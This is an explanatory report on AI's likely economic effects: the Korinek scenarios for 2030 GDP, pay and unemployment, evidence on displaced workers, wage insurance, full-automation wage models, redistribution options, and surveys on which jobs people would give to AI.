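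The automated share and the number of new tasks determine how much cognitive work is left for people. The ease of changing occupation measures how effectively a former office worker searches for a job in, say, construction, relative to someone who already worked outside the office. A value of 0.17 means the office worker's search is 17 percent as effective.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
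|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automated share of AI's work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of m and d for mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The lower values have better support. Trials and data from leading firms suggest gains of 0.30 to 0.45 today, while the 0.80 in the extreme scenario is a guess about how far models will improve. About half of the use of Claude's chat product looks like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use through companies' own software. The assumption of 50 new tasks per 100 automated matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the United States since 1987, but no historical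 period supports an assumption of zero.

### From cheaper tasks to a richer economy

Economists call the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital its total factor productivity. In the model, AI raises it by approximately

productivity gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a

The labour share is in the formula because AI lowers the cost only of work that people do, which makes up 60 percent of all costs. In the substantial scenario the gain is

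0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving diffusion halves the gain however good the models are. The extreme scenario's inputs give about 14 percent, slightly more than the 13.4 percent from the exact equations.

GDP rises by much more than 3 percent in the substantial scenario, reaching 8.3 percent above its level without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. Automated work needs computers, data centres and software, so the capital stock grows to 13.8 percent above its path without AI. Capital receives a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5 percent to output. Higher unemployment reduces output by about half a percent.

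### Why pay can lag behind output

Workers and the owners of capital share the productivity gain between them. To a first approximation,

0.6 × rise in pay + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital ≈ productivity gain

where the price of capital is what it costs to rent a machine or a data centre for a year. If firms can get as much capital as they want at the old price, workers receive the whole gain, and average pay rises by about 0.032/0.6, or more than 5 percent. If capital is slow to expand, firms bid up its price and its owners take part of the gain. In the substantial scenario the price of capital rises by 4.6 percent. That uses up 0.018 of an exact productivity gain of 0.029, and leaves enough to raise pay by only about 2 percent.

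The labour share also falls because automation shifts tasks from workers to capital. In the substantial scenario, firms use AI for 12 percent of all work and automate three-quarters of that, or 9 percent. New tasks replace a quarter of what they automate, so workers have a net loss of 6.75 percent of their tasks. The pay for those tasks goes to capital, which explains most of the fall in the labour share from 60 to 56 percent. The US labour share fell only slightly more than that over the four decades after 1980.

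### How sticky pay causes unemployment

If pay adjusted at once, lower demand for office workers would reduce their pay but cause almost no extra unemployment. Suppose AI lowers demand so much that employers want only 90 of their 100 office workers at current pay. In the model, a 1 percent pay cut raises the number of workers employers want by about half a percent, so pay would have to fall by 19 percent to keep all 100 in work. If it falls by only 10 percent in the first year, employers keep 95 and five lose their jobs.

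Pay often adjusts slowly, which economists call stickiness or rigidity. Most employers review basic pay about once a year and seldom cut it, so real pay often falls only through inflation. New hires' pay, however, moves almost one for one with productivity. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay in cognitive occupations makes half of its remaining adjustment each year. They argue that pay becomes less rigid when a shock is large and obviously permanent, and point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. But those were recessions, in which whole companies were visibly in trouble. A profitable bank that is automating its back office might find it easier to dismiss people than to cut everyone's pay.

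In the model, employers first stop replacing people who leave, and lay off staff only if that isn't enough. About 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs and start looking for work in a normal month, which adds up to roughly a quarter of the workforce between mid-2026 and 2030. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent, which employers could achieve by not replacing about one in seven of these leavers. Kaymak found a similar pattern in recent US data. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent, mostly in two years, which is too fast to happen without layoffs.

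In the online version, under the substantial scenario, 25 of every 1,000 American workers have to leave cognitive occupations by 2030. Of these, 18 have found work in other occupations and 7 are still between jobs.

### The economy of 2030 in the three scenarios

GDP and pay in the table are differences from an economy without AI in 2030, and employment is the change since mid-2026.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
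|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay, cognitive occupations | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay, other occupations | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment | | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did and raises GDP only slightly more than Acemoglu estimated. The substantial scenario is close to what a typical American expects, according to a survey done for the paper. It would feel like a strong boom to most people, with the economy growing 5.4 percent a year, faster than at the height of the dot-com boom, and unemployment lower than in most recessions. Office workers' pay would grow about as fast as it would have without AI, while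 pay for electricians and care workers would grow faster.

In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, unemployment would exceed its peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis while GDP grew by 15.4 percent a year. The cognitive wage would be 11.5 percent below its path without AI, or about 6 percent below its mid-2026 level, because pay normally rises over time. Labour's share of income would fall from about 60 percent to 45 percent, but the economy would be 32 percent larger, so workers as a group would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The owners of capital would receive 81 percent more than they would have without AI.

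Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI, and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Such a transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, the main US programmes for retired people. They add that earlier shocks, such as the arrival of Chinese imports, mostly did not lead to compensation on anything like that scale.

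Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. In the substantial scenario, about nine-tenths of the shift out of cognitive work comes from automated tasks that no new task replaces. The result therefore depends mainly on how many tasks AI automates and how many new ones replace them, and nobody can yet measure either well. The model's demand assumptions also push the result towards shrinkage, because it uses a single elasticity of substitution, 0.5, between any two pieces of work. If AI makes contract reviews cheaper, clients in the model buy somewhat more of them, but have no special reason to buy more of the interviews and court filings that go with them. The model so leaves out the extra cases that lower fees could bring a law firm, and the jobs those cases would preserve.

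### Stickier pay and scarcer capital

The speed at which pay adjusts determines how office workers bear the loss. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with four speeds.

| Time for pay to close half the gap | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pay adjusts at once) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 year (main version) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% |
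| About 2.4 years | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% |
| About 7 years | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% |

If pay is fully flexible, almost everyone keeps a job, but pay falls by two-fifths. If pay is very sticky, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. The unemployment rate alone would be a poor measure of the harm in either case. Pay stickiness makes little difference in the substantial scenario, where cognitive unemployment is 4.5 percent in the main version and 5.4 percent in the stickiest.

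The supply of capital matters more for workers as a whole. The main version assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of capital. If the stock grows by only 1 percent, average pay in the substantial scenario ends up 1.6 percent below its path without AI instead of 2.1 percent above it. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 9.2 percent below that path instead of 9.7 percent above. GDP still rises, by 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 21.3 percent in the extreme one.

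Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main figure is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. Without AI, US GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion and the capital stock about 3.5 times that, or $117 trillion. The substantial scenario needs roughly $16 trillion more capital, and the extreme scenario about $66 trillion more. Over three and a half years, the extreme scenario would take $19 trillion a year, more than half of GDP without AI. Falling chip prices and foreign lending could reduce the burden, but an economy that cannot build on this scale would have either less AI or scarcer capital, and so lower pay.

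This choice of input makes the scenarios look better for workers than a more cautious one would. In another version, Korinek and colleagues kept AI's abilities and use at their "substantial" levels but assumed scarce capital, no new tasks, 90 percent automation and the slowest movement between occupations. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income fell by 4.3 percent of GDP. Fully making up cognitive workers' lost income would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

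### How often office workers change occupation

The figure of 0.17 for the ease of changing occupation comes from US household surveys for 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work, 19 percent took a job outside them, so the odds of switching were 19 to 81, or 0.23. Among those from other occupations, 11 percent took a cognitive job, which gives odds of 0.12. The figure of 0.17 is the square root of the product of the two odds. Multiplying them cancels out the difference in how fast the two groups of occupations were hiring.

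The average combines groups of office workers with very different rates. Unemployed sales and clerical workers took a job outside cognitive occupations 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. If the displaced workers were mostly managers and professionals, a figure of about 0.09 would fit, which is close to the substantial scenario's. The extreme scenario's 0.04 is lower than any evidence supports. Korinek and colleagues reason that moving would be harder still if a large share of an occupation were looking for work at once.

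However, the model keeps this figure fixed even as pay outside the office rises by a third. Some laid-off managers who would not consider becoming electricians today would presumably do so if the pay were that much better. They could not switch immediately, because many of these jobs require a licence. About 24 percent of US workers hold a certificate or licence, according to a policy paper by Anthropic (2026), which proposes federal money for states that make these quicker to get. The extreme scenario may therefore overstate unemployment in its later months but not in its first year or two.

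The workers who most need to move to other work are not always those who can do so most easily. Brookings (2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed US workers have jobs whose holders are generally well placed to manage a change, judging by their savings, age, skills and local opportunities. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, are not, and 86 percent of them are women. These workers are also the most likely to leave cognitive occupations when they lose a job, which suggests that many do so out of necessity.

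### What losing a job costs

In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent, and people who change occupation bear most of that loss. The model instead assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job outside cognitive work immediately earns what everyone else there earns, which in the substantial scenario is about 6 percent more than office pay.

Huckfeldt found that displaced workers who switched occupation had initial earnings losses more than twice as large as those who found a job in the same one. Those who stayed in their occupation caught up within four years, but those who switched still earned markedly less a decade later. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of switching, because people with weaker prospects are more likely to have to switch. Forsythe (2018) found that, after losing a job, low earners within an occupation tended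 to move to lower-ranked occupations and high earners to higher-ranked ones, and that nearly a third of displaced workers moved up.

Technological change increases the earnings that workers lose after losing a job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills that employers asked for in online vacancies to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the old occupation require new skills, and workers without them move to lower-paid occupations that still use their existing skills. Bana found that workers from shrinking occupations had far fewer opportunities to find similarly paid work than workers from shrinking industries. An accountant at a failing retailer can do the same work for a hospital, unless hospitals are also automating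 their accounting.

In ordinary times, the losses workers suffer from technology may still be moderate. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, using 40 years of data, found that workers from occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and that their pay losses were more than 3 percent larger. They tended to move into more routine jobs, which would now leave many of them exposed to AI. People displaced at ages 25 to 35 accumulated less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

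Economists disagree about whether displaced workers lose more from lower hourly pay or from less work. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, followed people who lost jobs in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 and found that most of their lasting loss came from hourly pay, which fell at once and recovered slowly if at all. *Employment, hours, and earnings consequences of job loss* uses government surveys from 1984 to 2016 and finds that people who moved from one full-time job to another lost fairly little pay, and that most of the loss came from difficulty finding full-time work. The results may differ partly because a survey that compares the new job with the old one misses the raises people would have received if they had stayed.

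The latest edition of that survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers 3.3 million people who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025. That is 746,000 more than in the previous edition. About 62 percent of the 3.3 million lost jobs in cognitive occupations, which matches those occupations' share of employment, so office workers were not losing long-held jobs unusually often. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of the displaced workers were working again, 18.3 percent were looking for work, and the rest had left the labour force. The survey covers many causes of job loss besides AI.

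It had become harder, though, to find work at the same pay. Of the people who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent two years earlier. More than a quarter earned at least 20 percent less. Among former office and administrative staff, 29.5 percent were still looking for work and 6.7 percent had left the labour force, compared with 13.0 and 21.9 percent of former production workers. The occupational figures come from small samples, but they suggest that displaced office workers would add more to the unemployment rate than displaced factory workers do.

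Including these losses in the model would barely change its averages. If the 1.8 percent of workers who move out of cognitive work in the substantial scenario each lost 15 percent of their pay, total pay would fall by about 0.3 percent, compared with an average gain of 2.1 percent. But one of those workers who had earned $60,000 would lose $9,000 a year, possibly for a decade.

### Retraining and wage insurance

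Governments mostly try to reduce such losses by retraining people. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who trained under the main US federal programme from 2012 to 2024 with similar people who asked for help but received only job search assistance. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. At $12,000 a year, the later gain would more than offset the $9,000 loss above.

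Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations rather than from learning to work with AI. In the paper's first version, Hyman and colleagues found that people who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than other trainees. This supports the model, in which people move out of office work.

The results may not carry over to mass displacement. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the programme mainly served people with lower incomes, and warned against generalising from this group. A laid-off financial analyst on $110,000 is unlikely to gain from a course that leads to a $50,000 job. People who complete training may also be more determined than the people in the comparison group. Returns were also highest when US employers had unusually many vacancies, which made trainees easier to place.

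Wage insurance replaces part of displaced workers' lost pay when they take a lower-paid job. The US scheme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade pays workers aged 50 or over up to half of the gap for up to two years. A worker whose salary fell from $50,000 to $38,000 could receive $6,000 a year. Younger workers get training and longer unemployment benefits instead.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below 50, the age limit for wage insurance, using records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Rules for disability benefits also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms that had applied to the trade programme and been turned down. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. Over four years,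 eligible workers earned $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than otherwise similar workers, who earned $68,630 on average. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work sooner, and the effect on employment faded to zero after four years. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and training had similar long-run effects. Schemes in Canada and Germany had less effect, possibly because they were harder to use. In Canada, people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to qualify, and in Germany they had to apply before starting the new job.

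Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely to switch industry than others, although advocates had hoped it would encourage people to leave declining industries. It might therefore do little to help people enter a different kind of work, and the difficulty of doing so causes most of the unemployment in the extreme scenario. Its effect would also shrink if millions of people claimed it at once, because some would take jobs that other applicants would have filled.

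### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that laid-off workers spend less, which causes further layoffs in shops, restaurants and building firms. Including it would raise unemployment in the same occupations where displaced office workers are supposed to find jobs. The effect could be large in the extreme scenario, where cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 percent and much of the new income goes to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it than workers do. But the researchers also leave out the demand that comes from building data centres, as reviewers pointed out. An investment boom of the size the extreme scenario requires would employ many people while it lasted. The greatest danger would come if investors stopped building after firms had already cut their staff.

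An ordinary recession would also raise unemployment above the model's figures. Huckfeldt found that people who lose their jobs in recessions are more likely to have to change occupation, and lose more when they do. A recession would also make the scenarios hard to tell apart, because either a recession or rapid automation could cause unemployment to rise in 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the US labour share was already at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Since the model starts from 60 percent, comparisons with official data should use the change in the share instead of its level.

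Rapid progress in robots would raise GDP and remove some of the jobs that displaced office workers would otherwise move into. Pay in other occupations would rise by less than the 34 percent in the model, and might fall. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) found in *Robotization and occupational mobility* that workers' chances of moving to a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. Before 2030, the model's omission of rapid progress in robots probably matters less than weak consumer demand, because robots cost less than people for few tasks.

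The model also omits adjustments that would make mass unemployment less likely. It assumes that everyone who changes occupation first becomes unemployed, and that AI doesn't affect the number of people in the labour force. In past shifts, much of the adjustment came from older workers retiring and young people starting in a different field. More of this would lower the unemployment rate, though early retirement is a loss for people who wanted to keep working.

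The model probably also understates how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas, which determines how productive people are in general, is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than without AI. Korinek and colleagues treat that as a lower bound because, in the model, better research never leads to better AI. If it did, the inputs to AI's abilities would grow faster, and so would GDP and displacement.

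Government policy could make the adjustment easier or harder. Anthropic's policy paper proposes wage insurance and savings accounts for all working-age adults while unemployment is around 5 percent, then longer unemployment benefits and direct support for the worst-hit industries if it reaches about 10 percent. Unemployment benefits would keep up consumer spending, and the paper cites evidence that extending them in the last two US downturns did little to discourage people from looking for work. At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm.

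Such rules would limit the spread of AI, reducing both the displacement and the gain in GDP. Restricting data centres would be a riskier way to slow AI, because it would also make capital scarcer. If firms kept automating, the owners of existing data centres could charge more, and workers' pay would lag further behind output.

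## What would happen to wages if machines could do almost any work?

In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, displaced office workers can still find jobs outside the office. If AI and robots could do nearly every task, cognitive and physical, that option would disappear. Economists who model this case mostly agree that people could still have jobs, but disagree about what those jobs would pay. Wages would depend on whether machines ever take over the last tasks, how fast firms can add machines, and whether land or energy becomes scarce.

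### Having a job and earning a living

Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth employing. In his Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of an investor who types faster than any secretary. The investor hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that the secretary gives up less by doing it than the investor would.

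The same logic applies to AI while computing power is limited. In Smith's example, the computing power needed for a medical appointment worth $1,000 could instead do $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but using AI for it would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

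Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from employing people, but their pay could still be too low to buy food, as Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Suppose computing that replaces an hour of a paralegal's work costs $2. No law firm will pay more than $2 for that hour, so a paralegal would earn at most $80 for a 40-hour week. A US firm could not legally offer the job at that wage, because the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour.

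The $2 is a market price, however, and can rise. If chip designers would pay $30 for the same computing, the paralegal could earn up to $30 an hour. Smith expects this competition to continue, because a richer society always finds more uses for AI. But if firms can build and run more computing for $2, they will do so until the price falls back to $2. High pay depends on computing staying scarce, which Smith suggests the rising cost of chip factories could ensure. He also favours legal limits on data centres so that they do not use up the land and energy people need. Horses faced a similar problem when the car arrived, because they kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but the land and care they required became more valuable in other uses.

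### When new technology has to raise pay

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove that new technology raises the average wage under certain conditions. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) shows the reason with simple arithmetic. If competition pushes a product's price down to its cost, then

wage × hours of labour + cost of capital = price

Suppose an economy makes only one product, and we fix its price at $100 so that wages show how much of it workers can buy. Each unit takes four hours of labour and $20 of capital, which leaves $80 for the workers, or $20 an hour. A new machine cuts the labour to one hour and raises the capital to $60. At the old wage a firm would make $20 profit on each unit, so firms compete for workers until the wage reaches $40. Labour's share of income falls from 80 to 40 percent, but the hourly wage doubles.

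As in Korinek and colleagues' model, workers receive the whole gain only if the price of capital stays fixed. If that price rose by a third, to $80 per unit, the wage would be back at $20.

Caselli and Manning extend the result to many products and many kinds of worker. The average wage then rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and in most data they have become cheaper. Some groups can still lose, and pay for some skills can fall to zero. If people can move freely between occupations, everyone gains.

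The proof also assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, that technology does not weaken competition, and that labour is the only input whose supply cannot grow. It compares the economy before the change with the economy after it has fully adjusted, and does not cover the years between. Caselli and Manning accept that the proof does not apply to robots identical to people, because labour would no longer be scarce. Wages would then fall to zero, but so would prices, in what they call an economy of "total abundance". The economy would take time to reach that state, and their result does not predict pay during that time.

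### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks every year. In the model, firms need all the tasks and cannot easily replace one with another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and capital grows only as fast as people save.

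Pay rises or falls depending on whether automation's productivity effect outweighs its displacement effect. Once machines can do enough tasks, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and they then earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the work. The threshold depends on the amount of capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, where one unit does as much of an automated task as one person. Labour stops being scarce when machines can do 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent, of tasks. With twice the capital, the threshold is 90 percent.

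The table applies their equations and starting values. Output and pay are changes from the start.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Pay | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | Starting level | | | 66% |
| 80% | Starting level | +31% | −56% | 22% |
| 80% | Doubled | +114% | +19% | 37% |
| 100% | Doubled | +139% | −64% | 10% |

If machines become able to do 80 percent of tasks before their number grows, wages fall by more than half. If the capital stock doubles in the meantime, wages rise. Once machines can do every task, more capital no longer raises wages, because a machine can replace a worker in any task.

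Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. In the second, machines can do every task within 20 years, and wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation. In the third, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains, so wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up.

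After full automation, output in these simulations grows by 18 percent a year. That rate follows almost directly from the assumption that capital produces half its own value in output each year, so it is weak evidence about how fast a real economy would grow. The collapse in pay is a more robust result because it happens no matter how much people save.

The model may also overstate how much investment helps wages, since machines in it learn new tasks at the same speed whatever the capital stock. Acemoglu analyses an economy in which more capital can lower wages, because it leads firms to automate more.

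### Would workers be better off without AI?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result for the same end state. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computing can eventually do all work and that its supply grows without limit. A worker's pay then settles at the value of the computing needed to replace them, as in the $2 example. Output grows with computing while pay does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Yet workers' total pay never falls below its level before AI.

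The proof uses a hypothetical zone without AI, where 1 percent of workers move and produce what they used to produce. If that output were worth more than their current pay, the move would raise the economy's total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes total output, so their current pay must be at least the value of what they would produce in the zone.

The argument works because people in Restrepo's starting economy use no scarce input except their own skill. Real workers need buildings, vehicles and machines, whose owners could earn more by renting them to the AI economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, pay after full automation equals what people would earn in an economy with no capital. The two results are therefore compatible. Workers would earn at least as much as they could without machines, but that is far less than they earn now.

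Restrepo accepts that the argument also fails if land or energy is scarce, but expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, combined income from wages and land would still rise. Landowners would benefit, but tenants would face higher rents without receiving any income from land.

Barnett expects such scarcity to lower wages in the end. Firms can build more machines but not more land, so each extra unit of labour, human or artificial, eventually adds less output. In the economy he describes, if land receives 10 percent of income, a hundredfold increase in labour and machines lowers pay by 37 percent. Productivity growth of 58 percent would offset that, so pay could keep rising for a long time. His pessimism depends on innovation slowing as it nears physical limits. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three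 chance within 100.

The models differ mainly in what stays scarce.

| | Can machines do every task? | What limits production | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | No | Labour only | Rises |
| Korinek and Suh, unlimited tasks | Never quite | Labour and saving | Rises if investment keeps up with automation |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Yes | Saving | Collapses |
| Restrepo | Yes | Computing | At least as high as with no machines, but capped |
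| Barnett | Yes | Land, energy and other fixed resources | Eventually falls below subsistence |

### The last tasks that need people

Pay could rise very steeply if even a few essential tasks still needed people. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks because the rest of the economy cannot grow without them. In Korinek and Suh's model, with unlimited capital, pay would reach almost nine times its starting level when machines could do 80 percent of tasks, and over 140 times when they could do 95 percent. At 100 percent, it would fall to about a third of its starting level. No economy has unlimited capital, and the gains would be much smaller if customers could easily do without the remaining tasks. But pay could still rise until machines could do almost all tasks and then collapse, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

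Historical evidence suggests that a shortage of labour limits the value of extra capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares capital to hammers, which are worth less when there are too few hands to use them. The essay cites a review of 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. It also notes that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if machines could already replace it easily. This evidence comes from economies in which many tasks still needed people, so it cannot show whether AI will leave any such tasks.

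High pay also gives firms a strong reason to automate a bottleneck. If replacing an hour of the last essential work took computing worth $2,000, the people doing it could earn up to $2,000 an hour, but their pay would fall as computing became cheaper. Restrepo concludes that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, provided some finite amount of computing can do the work. People may keep doing work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality and crafts, because their labour costs less than the computing needed to replace it.

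How suddenly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing power is plentiful and software is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers with a skill that AI cannot yet match may then earn a large premium, but lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks.

Bottlenecks would last if society reserved some work for people even if machines could do it. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. The number of these jobs would depend partly on how much customers value a human provider.

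### Who would receive the income?

In the last row of the table based on Korinek and Suh's equations, output more than doubles while pay falls by almost two-thirds, so someone who lives entirely on wages would be much poorer. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and it would gain little value from automation.

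Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Ownership of listed shares is more concentrated than wealth as a whole, at over 0.9. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

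**Taxes on capital.** Trammell and Patel argue that if labour's share falls to zero, a global and highly progressive tax on capital will be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy, and asks who would pay such a tax. While people are still needed, workers would pay part of it through lower wages. In the one-product economy above, a tax that added 10 percent to the cost of capital would cut the wage from $40 to $34. The government could give the $6 back, but firms would also have less reason to invest. A tax in one country might also move data centres to another.

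Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, therefore recommend relying first on consumption taxes, which do not penalise saving. They would also heavily tax rents, the returns above what investors need to justify investing. In theory such taxes do not discourage investment, but in practice it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky venture that succeeded. A tax on robots or computing would become appropriate only later, if AI systems produced most of the economy's value and used much of it for purposes other than human consumption. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital would then be about 4 percent, the rate at which people discount the future.

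**Shared ownership.** Governments could instead give people a share of the capital through public investment funds or individual accounts. Anthropic proposes accounts funded partly with shares in AI companies, but concedes that they grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 5 percent a year holds about $2,400 after 18 years, enough to pay $120 a year. Paying every American adult $15,000 a year at that return would take about $81 trillion of capital, more than two-thirds of the country's projected capital stock in 2030. Governments would have to buy that share or acquire it through taxes, so spreading ownership would cost least before AI companies become very valuable. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

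A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. At $15,000 per adult, it would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 12 percent of US GDP in 2030 without AI. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it would cost 9 percent because the economy would be larger. The main objection is that governments would have to keep raising the money from taxpayers, who could vote to cut the payments. That matters more if few people earn wages, because people without jobs can't put pressure on employers or governments by refusing to work.

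## Do people prefer services provided by people?

People could still earn wages if machines could do every task, provided enough customers paid extra for a human provider. Customers' willingness to pay extra depends on why they want a human.

Customers may prefer a person because they expect a person to do the job better. That reason disappears once AI does the job better, as it already does in diagnosing simulated patients. Customers may also want someone to be accountable for mistakes, as when a doctor loses a licence or a court orders a hospital to pay damages. This need for trust and accountability should weaken as AI systems build up records that customers can check and the companies behind them accept liability.

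Sometimes the customer is buying a relationship. A therapist knows the client's history, and the client may value that another person has chosen to listen. AI can remember a history, possibly better than a therapist with forty clients, but it gives up nothing by listening. Clients who care about that would still want a person, however good AI became. Other customers pay for status or rarity. A portrait by a well-known painter is valuable partly because few people can own one, and this rarity could matter more as AI makes ordinary pictures almost free.

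A preference for human service supports a job only if customers will pay for it. If an hour with a human tutor costs $40 and an hour with an equally good AI tutor costs $2, the human keeps only the families willing to pay at least $38 an hour more for a person. Most surveys and experiments charge participants nothing, so they can show that a preference exists but not how much people would pay for it.

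### Which jobs Americans would give to AI

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating a sample of them. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The share rose to 58 percent when they were asked to imagine AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

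Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but in their data the share appears to be only two-fifths. For 70 percent of occupations, respondents initially did not support automation. That figure fell by 28 percentage points when they were asked to consider better, cheaper AI.

Respondents considered it morally wrong to automate about 12 percent of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes and artists, according to Harvard's article on the survey, *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). The trade publication Search Engine Journal reported that, on a scale of moral objection from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, while search marketing strategists scored 2.31. For roughly another 30 percent of occupations, among them bakers, sports physicians and nuclear reactor operators, people remained doubtful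 about automation but did not find it repugnant. Some of that doubt may be about accountability, which a promise of better performance doesn't address.

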